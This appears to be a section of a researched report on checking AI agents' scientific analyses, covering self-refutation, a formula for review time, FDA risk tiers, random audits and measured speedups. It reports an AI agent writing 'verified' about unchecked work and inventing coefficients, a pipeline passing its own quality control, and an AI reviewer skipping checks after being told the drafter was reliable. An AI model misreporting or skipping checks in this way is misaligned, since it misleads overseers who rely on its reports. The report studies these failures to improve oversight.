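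The other agent trained language models to write in styles such as "formal" or "cheerful", then measured success largely by counting words typical of each style. David Africa, who graded this manuscript, pointed out that training on such text could raise the score by itself. An expert could have seen this fault in the plan before the agent ran anything. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, so a human decision at that point might have changed the outcome more than a review on the sixth day.

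The experts may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the manuscripts and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. There were also only two papers, although an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated many of the same failures on one of them.

### Agents that try to refute their own findings

Fa and Culjak, who showed that agents could reach opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression from the same survey, propose using agents mainly to attack claims. They argue that scientists have long known they should try to refute their own results, but each attempt took time away from the next paper. With an agent, such attempts take scientists almost no time. Under their "falsification-first" standard, a result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. The agent that produced the analysis also acts as its critic, proposing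 other explanations and running checks that should overturn the conclusion if it came from confounding, selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Journals would ask for a runnable copy of each analysis and encourage reviewers to use their own agents to test its main claim.

For example, the clinic's agent would have to assume that its finding of no benefit was false and ask what could have hidden a real benefit. It might try removing extreme values, and the half-hour benefit would appear once the twelve zeros were gone.

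Fa and Culjak point to a working system, POPPER, that designs a series of such tests and combines their results using e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the claim is false. Suitably constructed e-values from successive tests can be multiplied, so results of 4, 3 and 2 give 24. If the claim is false, the product will reach 20 at most 5% of the time, however many tests the agent runs. This limits false positives caused by chance, but not those caused by irrelevant tests. In one of POPPER's false positives, the agent found a genetic association in one type of blood cell and took it as evidence of gene regulation that wasn't there.

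The main objection to self-refutation is that the same system chooses how to challenge a claim and judges whether the claim holds up. An agent that interprets a zero as a sleepless night has no reason to question that interpretation. The supervision cases support the objection. The Boston University pipeline passed its own quality control, and Schwartz found that Claude wrote "verified" about things it had not checked, in one case inventing coefficients that were not in the paper.

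Even good criticism may not lead to a better analysis. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, a subagent that saw only the finished manuscript never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The lead agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Because both manuscripts were poor, the experiment also can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

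An agent can also seem to refute a true claim by analysing the data badly. In the vitamin D experiment, the agent that had to find no association was instructed to ignore the survey's sampling design in its main model and to adjust for very few variables. A critic told to break a result could do the same, so someone has to judge whether its criticism is fair.

The clinic can still have the agent run attacks on the claim, which takes little effort, without letting it judge the results. In step 2, the statistician chooses some of the attacks and writes down which outcomes would count against the claim. A separate agent that hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning can add more attacks. In step 6, the statistician and the specialist decide whether the claim withstood them.

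Some alternative explanations will remain no matter who judges them. Fa and Culjak hold that an agent's findings in the empirical sciences are hypotheses until experiments confirm them, because reanalysing the same data can't replace a new measurement. No agent can tell from the clinic's files how the patients without recordings slept. The clinic could find out by repeating the trial with a sensor under the mattress, where restless patients can't remove it.

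## Allocating expert time by risk

The clinic's seven-step procedure takes several people's time for a single trial. A laboratory whose agents finish dozens of analyses a week can't review them all that way, and most don't need it. An error in a chart for an internal meeting might waste an hour, but an error in a trial's main result could end the development of a drug that works. The laboratory therefore has to decide how much expert time to give each analysis.

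### Likelihood, cost and ease of detection

How much expert time an analysis needs depends on how likely it is to contain an error, how much harm an error would do if missed, and how easily a reviewer could find it. An agent that has processed the same wristband export fifty times is less likely to mishandle it than an export from a new device. The harm depends on what people will do with the result and has little to do with how difficult the analysis was. Ease of detection depends on what the reviewer looks at. A reviewer could spot the clinic's zeros in a minute in a sorted table of recordings but might need an hour to infer them from the script.

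None of these factors alone is enough to set the depth of review. An analysis that is probably wrong may not need a check if anyone can easily redo it. A serious error that reviewers can't find by reading doesn't justify more hours of reading, but it may justify a different kind of check.

### How long to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint, combines the three quantities in a formula. An AI-written draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the reviewer needs k minutes on average to find it, and is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any earlier one. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/k). With k = 5, that is 63% after five minutes and 95% after fifteen. Repairing an error costs R minutes. Missing it costs c minutes downstream, often of somebody else's time. The expected total is

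V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/k)) + c × e^(−V/k)].

The reviewer should keep checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute. At the start, a minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/k, and each find saves c − R, because the reviewer pays for the repair but avoids the downstream cost. Checking therefore pays only if q × (c − R)/k is greater than 1, which means that q must be above

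q* = k/(c − R).

As the reviewer works, the probability that the draft still contains an unfound error falls from q to q × e^(−V/k). Once it reaches q*, another minute no longer pays for itself. That happens after

V* = k ln(q/q*)

minutes, which is the best checking time. Lijo points out that the mathematics comes from B. O. Koopman's work on search for the US Navy in the 1940s and 1950s.

Suppose k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and 10% of drafts contain an error. The best checking time then depends on the downstream cost:

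| Cost of an escaped error | q* | Best checking time | Drafts accepted with an error | Clean audits needed before checking can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10% | None | 10% | 29 |
| 600 minutes | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 352 |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.083% | 24 minutes | 0.083% | 3,588 |

In the tier with the smallest loss from an error, q is at the threshold, so the first minute of checking only breaks even. From the middle tier to the highest, the loss from an error rises tenfold but the checking time only doubles, because it grows with the logarithm of the loss.

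Checking one draft from each tier takes about 36 minutes in all. If the reviewer split that time evenly, the expected total time for the three drafts, including repairs and escaped errors, would rise from 54 minutes to 98. The reviewer would be spending too much time on the draft where an error hardly matters.

These times are far too short for most scientific analyses, but the same formula applies to longer reviews. If finding an error takes an hour instead of five minutes, and the repair and downstream costs also grow twelvefold, the two upper tiers need about 2.5 and 4.8 hours.

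The formula also implies that a better agent may not reduce the number of errors that get past review. With c at 600 minutes, the reviewer stops when the remaining risk reaches 0.85%, whether the agent's error rate started at 10% or 1%. The better agent cuts the checking time from 12 minutes to less than one, but the same share of drafts goes out with an error. That share falls only when the agent's error rate is below q*, where the reviewer doesn't check at all.

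Making errors easier to find reduces escapes. If requiring the agent to print the row count and the removed rows after every exclusion cuts k from five minutes to two, the best checking time drops to 7 minutes and the escape rate to 0.34%. If k rises to 20 minutes, the reviewer should spend 22 minutes, and 3.4% of drafts still escape with an error. If k exceeds 59 minutes, checking isn't worth the reviewer's time, and the laboratory should look for another kind of check, such as a data contract.

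### How many clean audits it takes to stop

A laboratory can skip review when q is below q*, but it has to estimate q from thoroughly audited drafts. If the true error rate were q*, the chance that n audited drafts were all clean would be (1 − q*)^n. The laboratory needs about 3/q* clean audits to bring that chance down to 5%, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The last column of the table gives the precise numbers.

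In the middle tier, 352 audits of 12 minutes each would take about 70 hours and would still miss some errors. If an audit finds only half of the errors present, the laboratory needs about 700 audits. The test is also hard to pass, since an agent whose true error rate is half of q* would have only a 22% chance of getting through 352 audits without a defect.

The audits are evidence of the agent's reliability only on the kind of task that the laboratory audited. A clean record on summary tables is weak evidence about survival models, and the laboratory has to audit each new version of the agent separately. A sleep clinic that runs one trial a year will never collect enough audits to justify checking the agent's work less.

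### The cost of trusting too much

The best checking time depends on the reviewer's belief about q, which may be wrong for the reasons that cause automation bias and complacency. Lijo works out what this costs. If the reviewer believes that the error rate is m times lower than it is, but still checks a little, the average loss per draft is

k × (m − 1 − ln m).

In the middle tier, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is actually 10% spends less than a minute on each draft instead of 12, and the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The reviewer seems to save about 12 minutes per draft on review and repairs, but the total time rises by 33.5 minutes after including the time lost to the extra errors.

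A reviewer who trusts the agent ten times too little loses only 7 minutes per draft, all of it to needless checking. The same imbalance applies to guesses about how much time an error will waste downstream. If an error wastes 6,000 minutes and the reviewer assumes 600, the reviewer loses about 34 minutes per draft, compared with 7 for the opposite mistake. A laboratory that is unsure which tier an analysis belongs in should therefore choose the higher one.

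### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs written by another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, against companies' quarterly filings. Each brief had nine figures for three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 600, so a full check of nine lines counted as 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

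When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more lines as the rate rose, but the increase was more abrupt than the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more it looked up every line in every review. Partial checks would have been useful, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

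In the test of over-trust, 30% of 40 briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine wrong figures, compared with none when it had the true rate. Based on the time values in the instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused a loss of 135 minutes per brief downstream. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so all of the harm came from lookups it didn't make.

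Lijo also tried warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites other work on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection. A laboratory that uses an AI reviewer should probably delete the drafter's statements about its own reliability before giving the reviewer the files.

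The experiment is weak evidence about scientists. It comes from one author's preprint, had no human participants, and tested one reviewer model whose instructions stated the costs. A model that compares 27 minutes with the expected cost of an error is largely doing the arithmetic it was given. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run but did not register them with an outside body. Claude helped prepare the paper, run the experiment and write the code.

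The Haiku model, which made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, is a small example of the clean-audit rule. If the briefs were independent, its error rate would be below 2.1% with 95% confidence, well under the 4.5% at which a full check is worthwhile, and the review would have been unnecessary. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they count as fewer than 140 independent audits.

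### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that a reviewer will eventually find any error, but a programmer who compares the script with the plan won't find a fault in the plan itself. If the reviewer can't find half of all errors for this reason, the best checking time in the middle tier falls from 12 minutes to 9, and the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 5.8%. More time with the same reviewer would barely lower the escape rate, but an hour with the sleep specialist might lower it more.

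It also assumes that the first minute of checking is as productive as any other, but a reviewer has to open the files and understand the analysis before finding anything. In the middle tier, checking saves about 42 minutes per draft on average, so a reviewer who needs an hour to get started should either skip the check or do it properly for several similar drafts at once. In the top tier, checking saves about 570 minutes, so an hour of preparation makes little difference.

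Lijo's model allows only one error per draft, while the clinic's analysis had four. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that repairs never introduce new errors. When Lijo simulated other patterns of search, the logarithmic rule failed, but over-trust still never led to better work. People also may not search at a constant rate. They tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so k may rise as the agent improves.

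The hardest input to supply is c, which Lijo doesn't measure. Nobody can convert harm to a patient into minutes of rework in a way that everyone would accept. The formula also gives the same result for a small chance of a disaster and a large chance of a nuisance if the average harm is equal. It is therefore more useful for sorting analyses into tiers than for setting exact review times.

### How regulators set the tiers

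The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also matches scrutiny to risk, but without a formula. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for showing that an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. The third step rates the model's risk by combining model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be.

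The draft gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The AI's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system uses images of vials to check how full they are. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the AI's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

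How much that sample lowers the risk depends on its size, which the example doesn't give. If 1% of the vials were underfilled and the manufacturer measured 20, there would be an 82% chance that none of those 20 was underfilled.

The two factors don't include the AI's error rate, so a company can't place a model in a lower tier by claiming that it is accurate. The tier determines how much evidence of accuracy the company should provide. The FDA may ask for little information about a low-risk model and for full details of the data, training and testing of a high-risk one. Similarly, under the clean-audit rule, a higher downstream cost lowers q* and so requires more audits. In a footnote, the FDA adds that some risk-management tools also consider how easily someone can detect the harm.

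If the clinic submitted its trial to the FDA and an agent's analysis were the only evidence that the drug works, both factors would be high. Having a second programmer rebuild the main result would reduce the agent's influence, but by less if the programmer and the agent worked from the same faulty plan.

The FDA published this text in January 2025 as a nonbinding draft. The agency's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still described it as a draft in mid-2026, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as awaiting finalization. Trade articles sometimes suggest otherwise. R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance* says the guidance "requires" certain controls. A final version may take time. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's commissioner and chief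 AI officer have left. The acting commissioner calls AI a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the work.

ICH M15, an international guideline on the use of models in drug development, became final on 29 January 2026 and covers AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026). The FDA and the European Medicines Agency published joint principles on 14 January that include a risk-based approach. However, adopting them is voluntary, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026).

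In clinical programming, the risk tiers come mainly from the industry. The PHUSE working group recommends reserving double programming for outputs that are both error-prone and potentially harmful, and each company decides how to apply this advice. The FDA's drug centre has not yet set any tiers for this work, but RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions and more* (2026) reports that it plans a supplement on software assurance for AI systems used in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

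The European Union's draft Annex 22, which concerns AI in drug manufacturing, restricts the type of AI that companies may use in the top tier. KQ2's *When an AI agent runs the analysis, who signs the record?* (2026), an article by the compliance-software company Kivo, explains that under the 2025 draft, companies could not use models that keep learning during use for critical manufacturing tasks. They could use them for less critical tasks with documented human oversight. A task is critical if its output feeds a decision that affects, for example, product quality or safety, however simple the science. Kivo says the text is still being revised and a final version is expected at the end of 2026. The annex would not cover the clinic's trial analysis, which isn't part of manufacturing.

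### The Purolea letter

Binding rules can require human review even where the checking model would skip it. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, concerns a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs and told FDA inspectors it had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA wrote that the company had to review such documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules, and that failing to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), an existing quality-control regulation.

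The inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which the law requires. The company said it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. Someone who didn't know the law might not have noticed the omission when reading the agent's documents.

If the company resumes production with AI help, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The letter makes no exception for low-risk output, so a company under these rules can vary how deeply it reviews a document but can't exempt any tier from human review.

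The letter concerns manufacturing records rather than data analysis, and AI was one of many problems. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Kivo calls it the first formal FDA warning letter to address the use of AI agents directly, but NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth to mention AI.

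### Random audits of low-risk work

A laboratory that stops checking its lowest-stakes tier will not notice if the agent gets worse. In the 60-minute tier, skipping the check is reasonable while 10% of drafts contain an error. If a software update raised the rate to 30%, each draft would warrant between five and six minutes of checking, but the laboratory would not know to start checking again.

Random audits can reveal a rise in the error rate among low-risk analyses. Suppose the laboratory thoroughly checks 20 of these analyses each quarter, chosen at random after the agent has finished, and investigates if five or more have an error. If the audits find every error, the laboratory would investigate needlessly in about 4% of quarters while the error rate stays at 10%, and would investigate in 76% of quarters if the rate rises to 30%. The audits also let reviewers rely on a measured error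 rate instead of their impressions, which is the best protection against over-trust in this model.

The FDA is considering a similar approach for medical devices. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes the agency's August discussion paper on accepting more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of samples. The FDA asks for comments on the paper, which sets no rules.

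Audits estimate rates well but are poor at catching a single dangerous case. If the laboratory audits one in 20 low-risk analyses, and a high-stakes analysis has been placed in that tier by mistake, the audit has a 95% chance of missing it. The laboratory therefore needs a separate safeguard against assigning analyses to the wrong tier.

### Who assigns the tier

An agent that has read the data and the plan can still assign the wrong tier, because the misunderstanding that causes an error can also make the analysis look safe. An agent that mistakes the wristband zeros for sleepless nights would see nothing unusual in the data and report a routine calculation. An agent that drops the patients without recordings might label the step as data cleaning, which Springer Nature's guidance puts in its lowest-risk class. In both cases, an analysis that needs close review would be assigned minimal review.

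Lijo's reviewer let wrong figures through because it had been told that the drafter was reliable. An agent's low estimate of its own error rate could have the same effect.

The clinic can avoid this by having the sleep specialist and the statistician assign the tier when they approve the plan, before the agent produces anything. They can judge how serious the consequences of an error would be from the decision the result will support. They can also put certain steps in the top tier by rule, such as excluding patients or changing the main outcome. The agent may ask for a higher tier, for example after finding an unexpected number of missing values, but only a person may lower the tier.

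People have reasons to choose a low tier too, especially near a deadline. In its draft, the FDA has companies assess the risk of their own models but strongly encourages them to discuss the assessment with it early. It also asks them to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how they use the AI. A laboratory could have someone outside the project confirm each low rating, which takes a few minutes if the plan states what the result is for.

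The tier also has to change when an analysis is put to a new use. The clinic might ask an agent for a quick chart of missing recordings for a staff meeting, and nobody would check it closely. If the chart later appears in a paper as evidence that the drug makes patients restless, an error in it would do far more harm than anyone assumed when they decided to skip the review. If the clinic records the tier and intended use with the chart's provenance, whoever writes the paper can see that the chart still needs a full check.

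## Whether verification time cancels the speedup

An agent might finish in 20 minutes an analysis that would take a sleep clinic's statistician a week. The clinic saves less than a week, because people still have to write the instructions, check the work and repair it. Whether it saves any time at all depends largely on verification time, the time experts spend checking an AI-performed analysis, excluding repair. A fair comparison also has to count the errors that reviewers miss.

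### Counting the whole workflow

Lijo measures time saved by comparing two complete workflows, one with AI and one without. Each starts when the worker receives the task and ends when the worker hands over a result for someone to use. If the work takes T_A hours on average with AI and T_B hours without it, the share of time saved is

τ = 1 − T_A / T_B.

On its own, this number looks better when people don't check. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to save 84 minutes rather than 56, but somebody else now has to deal with the two wrong figures.

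Lijo therefore adds excess escaped defects, δ, the share of results with an escaped defect when people use AI minus the share when they don't. An independent auditor has to inspect results from both workflows without knowing which is which. If the AI also catches people's own mistakes, δ can be negative.

When AI saves time but lets more defects through, the choice depends on how much harm a defect does. The break-even defect cost is the time saved per task divided by the extra defects per task:

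λ* = τ × T_B / δ.

If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per 100 tasks, λ* is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. Using AI then saves time overall only if an escaped defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

Lijo calculates this break-even point for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and a prompting overview took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes on average but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so the break-even point is a loss of about 47 minutes per additional wrong answer. A client who acted on a wrong answer would probably lose more than that.

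### A 40-hour analysis

Suppose an analysis takes the clinic's statistician 40 hours by hand. With an agent, the clinic spends 3 hours specifying the work and waiting for it, and 10 hours checking it. Even if the draft needs no repair, the AI route takes 13 hours, so it is at most 40/13, or 3.1, times faster. In general,

speedup ≤ H / (P + L + V),

where H is the unaided time, P the time spent specifying, L the time spent waiting and V the time spent checking. Computer scientists know this reasoning as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job can't remove the time that the other parts take. A perfect agent that worked instantly would shorten the wait, but the clinic would still spend the hours on specifying and checking.

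Repairs lower the speedup further. Suppose 30% of the agent's drafts contain a defect, the check finds two-thirds of these, and each repair takes 12 hours. Repairs then add 2.4 hours to the average analysis, and the speedup falls to 40/15.4, or 2.6. The check misses the other third, so 10% of the final results still contain a defect. The next table uses a defect rate of 5% for the statistician's own results.

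| Route | Hours per analysis | Speedup | Results with an escaped defect | Break-even defect cost, compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | 1 | 5% | – |
| Agent, no checking | 3 | 13.3 | 30% | 148 hours |
| Agent, 10 hours of checking, with repairs | 15.4 | 2.6 | 10% | 492 hours |

The unchecked route looks five times faster than the checked one. But checking and repair add 12.4 hours per analysis and remove 20 defects per 100 analyses, so they save time overall if each escaped defect takes more than 62 hours to deal with. If each takes more than 492 hours, or about 12 working weeks, the clinic would save time by doing the analyses by hand, unless it finds a better check.

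If a second programmer reimplements the whole analysis instead, that takes another 40 hours. The AI route then takes at least 43 hours, which is slower than working by hand. Reimplementation might still be worthwhile for a drug's main result. If repairs bring the total to 45 hours and only 1% of results go out with a defect, the clinic spends five extra hours per analysis to prevent four defects per 100 analyses. This saves time overall if each defect would lose the clinic more than 125 hours.

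The speedup also depends on what the clinic would have done without AI. A drug company that double-programs its main results by hand spends 80 hours on this analysis. Replacing the first programmer with an agent cuts the total to 43 hours before repairs, which is 1.9 times as fast. Comparing a checked AI analysis with an unchecked human one understates the speedup.

In this example, then, verification cancels the speedup only if checking and repair together take more than 37 hours.

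### Evidence from science

The best evidence would come from a randomised trial that measures how long scientists take to analyse data with and without an agent, including the time they spend checking. Lijo's table of published results contains no such trial, although it covers programmers, writers, consultants, customer-service staff and physicians. The studies of agents at Moorfields and Brookhaven, and those that used CERN data, were not such trials either.

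Case reports give the time spent on parts of the work, such as the hours Schwartz spent confirming that one formula was wrong, but one supervised project can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. The comparison should also include the hours spent on the expert checks called for in the Moorfields study, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*.

Some reports of large time savings cover only one stage of the work. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) describes AutoIND, an AI system that drafts documents for applications to test new drugs in people. AutoIND cut drafting time by about 97%, making drafting about 33 times faster, but experts still had to check that the documents were complete and to correct terminology. Suppose the drafting used to take 100 hours and expert review takes 50 hours either way.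 The total falls from 150 hours to 53, so the whole job is about 2.8 times faster.

### The six months in a Kosmos run

The largest claims about scientific analysis concern Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours, analysing the data and reading papers before it writes its reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that one run does the equivalent of about six months of a scientist's work.

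That figure comes from a poll of seven scientists who were early users, described in the company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). They supplied an objective, received the output and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Because only seven people answered, the 95% confidence interval for the average is wide, from about 3.8 to 8.4 months.

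Rodriques and Hinks write that "human estimates of time saved are intrinsically suspect", and they offer two further arguments. In three cases, Kosmos reproduced findings that had each taken people about four months, though they acknowledge that those people may not have worked on the findings full-time. The company also added up the steps in an average run, allowing 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and 2 hours for each of 166 data analyses. That gives 375 + 332 = 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month.

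The tally estimates how long a person would need to repeat everything Kosmos did, which may be much longer than they would need to reach the same conclusion. More than half of that time is for reading, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to analyse one dataset. Some of the analyses also produce nothing useful. Rodriques and Hinks report that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that the company often runs it several times on one objective.

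None of the three estimates subtracts the time people spend preparing data for a Kosmos run and checking the report. Mitchener and colleagues found that preparing the data differently led to different results. They also asked scientists to test 102 statements from three reports by doing their own analysis or searching the literature. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate overall. They found 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis accurate, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted results.

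Mitchener and colleagues call identifying the valuable findings "a time-intensive process" that requires experts. An average report has three or four narratives of 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims. At the measured accuracy, 15 to 21 of them would be wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. If each claim takes 2 hours to check, the time the company allows for one data analysis, the full check takes 150 to 200 hours. Dividing the company's figure of 707 hours by that time gives a speedup of at most 3.5 to 4.7. If each claim takes 15 minutes, the speedup is at most 28 to 38. The real figure probably lies between these ranges, because some claims need only a look at a paper and others need a new analysis.

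In one outside audit, *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) rebuilt the analyses behind three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation and compared each result with what randomly chosen genes would give.

Kosmos had proposed that the activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. Only four cell lines had complete data, and 76% of random five-gene sets correlated at least as strongly, so the auditors judged the hypothesis false. Another hypothesis named two genes that might predict the response of breast-cancer cells. One did no better than many random genes, but fewer than 0.4% of random genes matched the other, CDO1, which the auditors considered well supported. The last hypothesis was a 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer. It ranked patients better than about 98% of random scores, but its effect size was unremarkable, so the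 auditors called it uncertain.

Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate. But if only one finding in three holds up, a laboratory has to audit three findings, on average, to get one usable result. The months a scientist would have spent reaching a false conclusion also shouldn't count as time saved.

Both Kosmos papers date from November 2025, and a system built on newer models may make fewer errors. The speedup estimates would still need to account for the time spent on preparation and checking.

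### GDPval's review-and-redo estimate

The nearest evidence that includes review time comes from office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and reports. On a subset of 220 tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce an attempt, and graders rated its work better than the professional's 39% of the time.

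In the simplest scenario, an expert tries the model once, reviews the output, and does the whole task by hand if the output isn't good enough. The average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

which is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39.

| Model | Drafts rated better than the professional's work | Speedup counting only the model's time | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
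|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The models' speed ranking reverses once review and redoing are included. GPT-4o drafted fastest, but experts using it would have lost time because most of its drafts failed and every draft needed review. Trying GPT-4o repeatedly would have more than doubled the time.

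These speedup estimates may be too low. The calculation treats every draft that isn't better than the professional's work as needing a complete redo. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts acceptable but subpar, and rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that review gets faster as people grow familiar with a task, and that their calculation leaves out the time people spend reviewing each other's work.

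Other omissions make the speedups too high. The tasks came with complete instructions, so the calculation includes no time for writing them. It also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad draft, and leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

Lijo recalculated the one-try speedup without assuming that a failed draft needs a complete redo. If a repair takes anywhere from 0 to 404 minutes, GPT-5's speedup is between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit is 404/(4.5 + 109). GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the lower limit is weak evidence about current agents. A model that beat the professional 80% of the time, at the same speed, would reach about 2.1 on one try. But even perfect accuracy would not raise the speedup above 3.56 while experts spent 109 minutes on each review.

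Few of these tasks resemble a scientific analysis. If GDPval's average applies, reviewing a slide deck takes about a quarter of the time needed to make it, but finding a wrong inequality in someone else's survival model may take much longer.

### METR's programmers

Programmers are closer to scientists in that they also have to make sure AI-written code is correct. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes two experiments with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers recorded how long each task took, including time spent correcting the AI's work.

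In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Lijo reproduced this result from METR's data, which covers 246 tasks by 16 developers. An average that gives long tasks more weight shows a 24% increase in total hours. The interval for the 19% estimate just includes zero when it is calculated with a method designed for small groups. Because no developer did the same task both with and without AI, the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

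The result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began the second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. Ten developers returned, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), a speedup of about 1.2 times. For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), a speedup of about 1.04 times.

METR thinks the new figures are unreliable and the true speedup is probably higher. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants withheld tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some participants worked on other things while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken them.

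People's own estimates of AI's benefit are much larger. Respondents to METR's May survey (2026) estimated that AI made them three times faster at the median but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier mistakes. According to Lijo, the developers in the first trial misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. Such errors are another reason to be cautious about the Kosmos poll.

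METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a language model, rather than people, to estimate time savings. From 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff, the model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time the staff spent, the savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and considers the true gain substantially lower. The method has the same weakness as the tally of Kosmos's steps, since people with an agent may take on tasks they would never have done by hand.

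Time per task also doesn't determine how much a team can finish, because review can be a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of a company's "2x" mandate, describes this problem in its title. Suppose each of a laboratory's four scientists completes one 40-hour analysis a week by hand. Agents could draft dozens a week, but if only one of the four scientists can check them, at 10 hours each, the laboratory still finishes four trusted analyses a week. The other three scientists do gain time for different work.

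### Whether checking can get cheaper

The argument for a lasting ceiling on the speedup is that agents have sped up drafting far more than checking. At the clinic, eliminating every defect from the agent's drafts would raise the speedup only from 2.6 to 3.1, because the experts would still spend 10 hours looking for errors. They can't skip those hours without good evidence that the agent is reliable. The investigator who answers for the trial also has to understand the analysis, which takes time even when the analysis has no errors.

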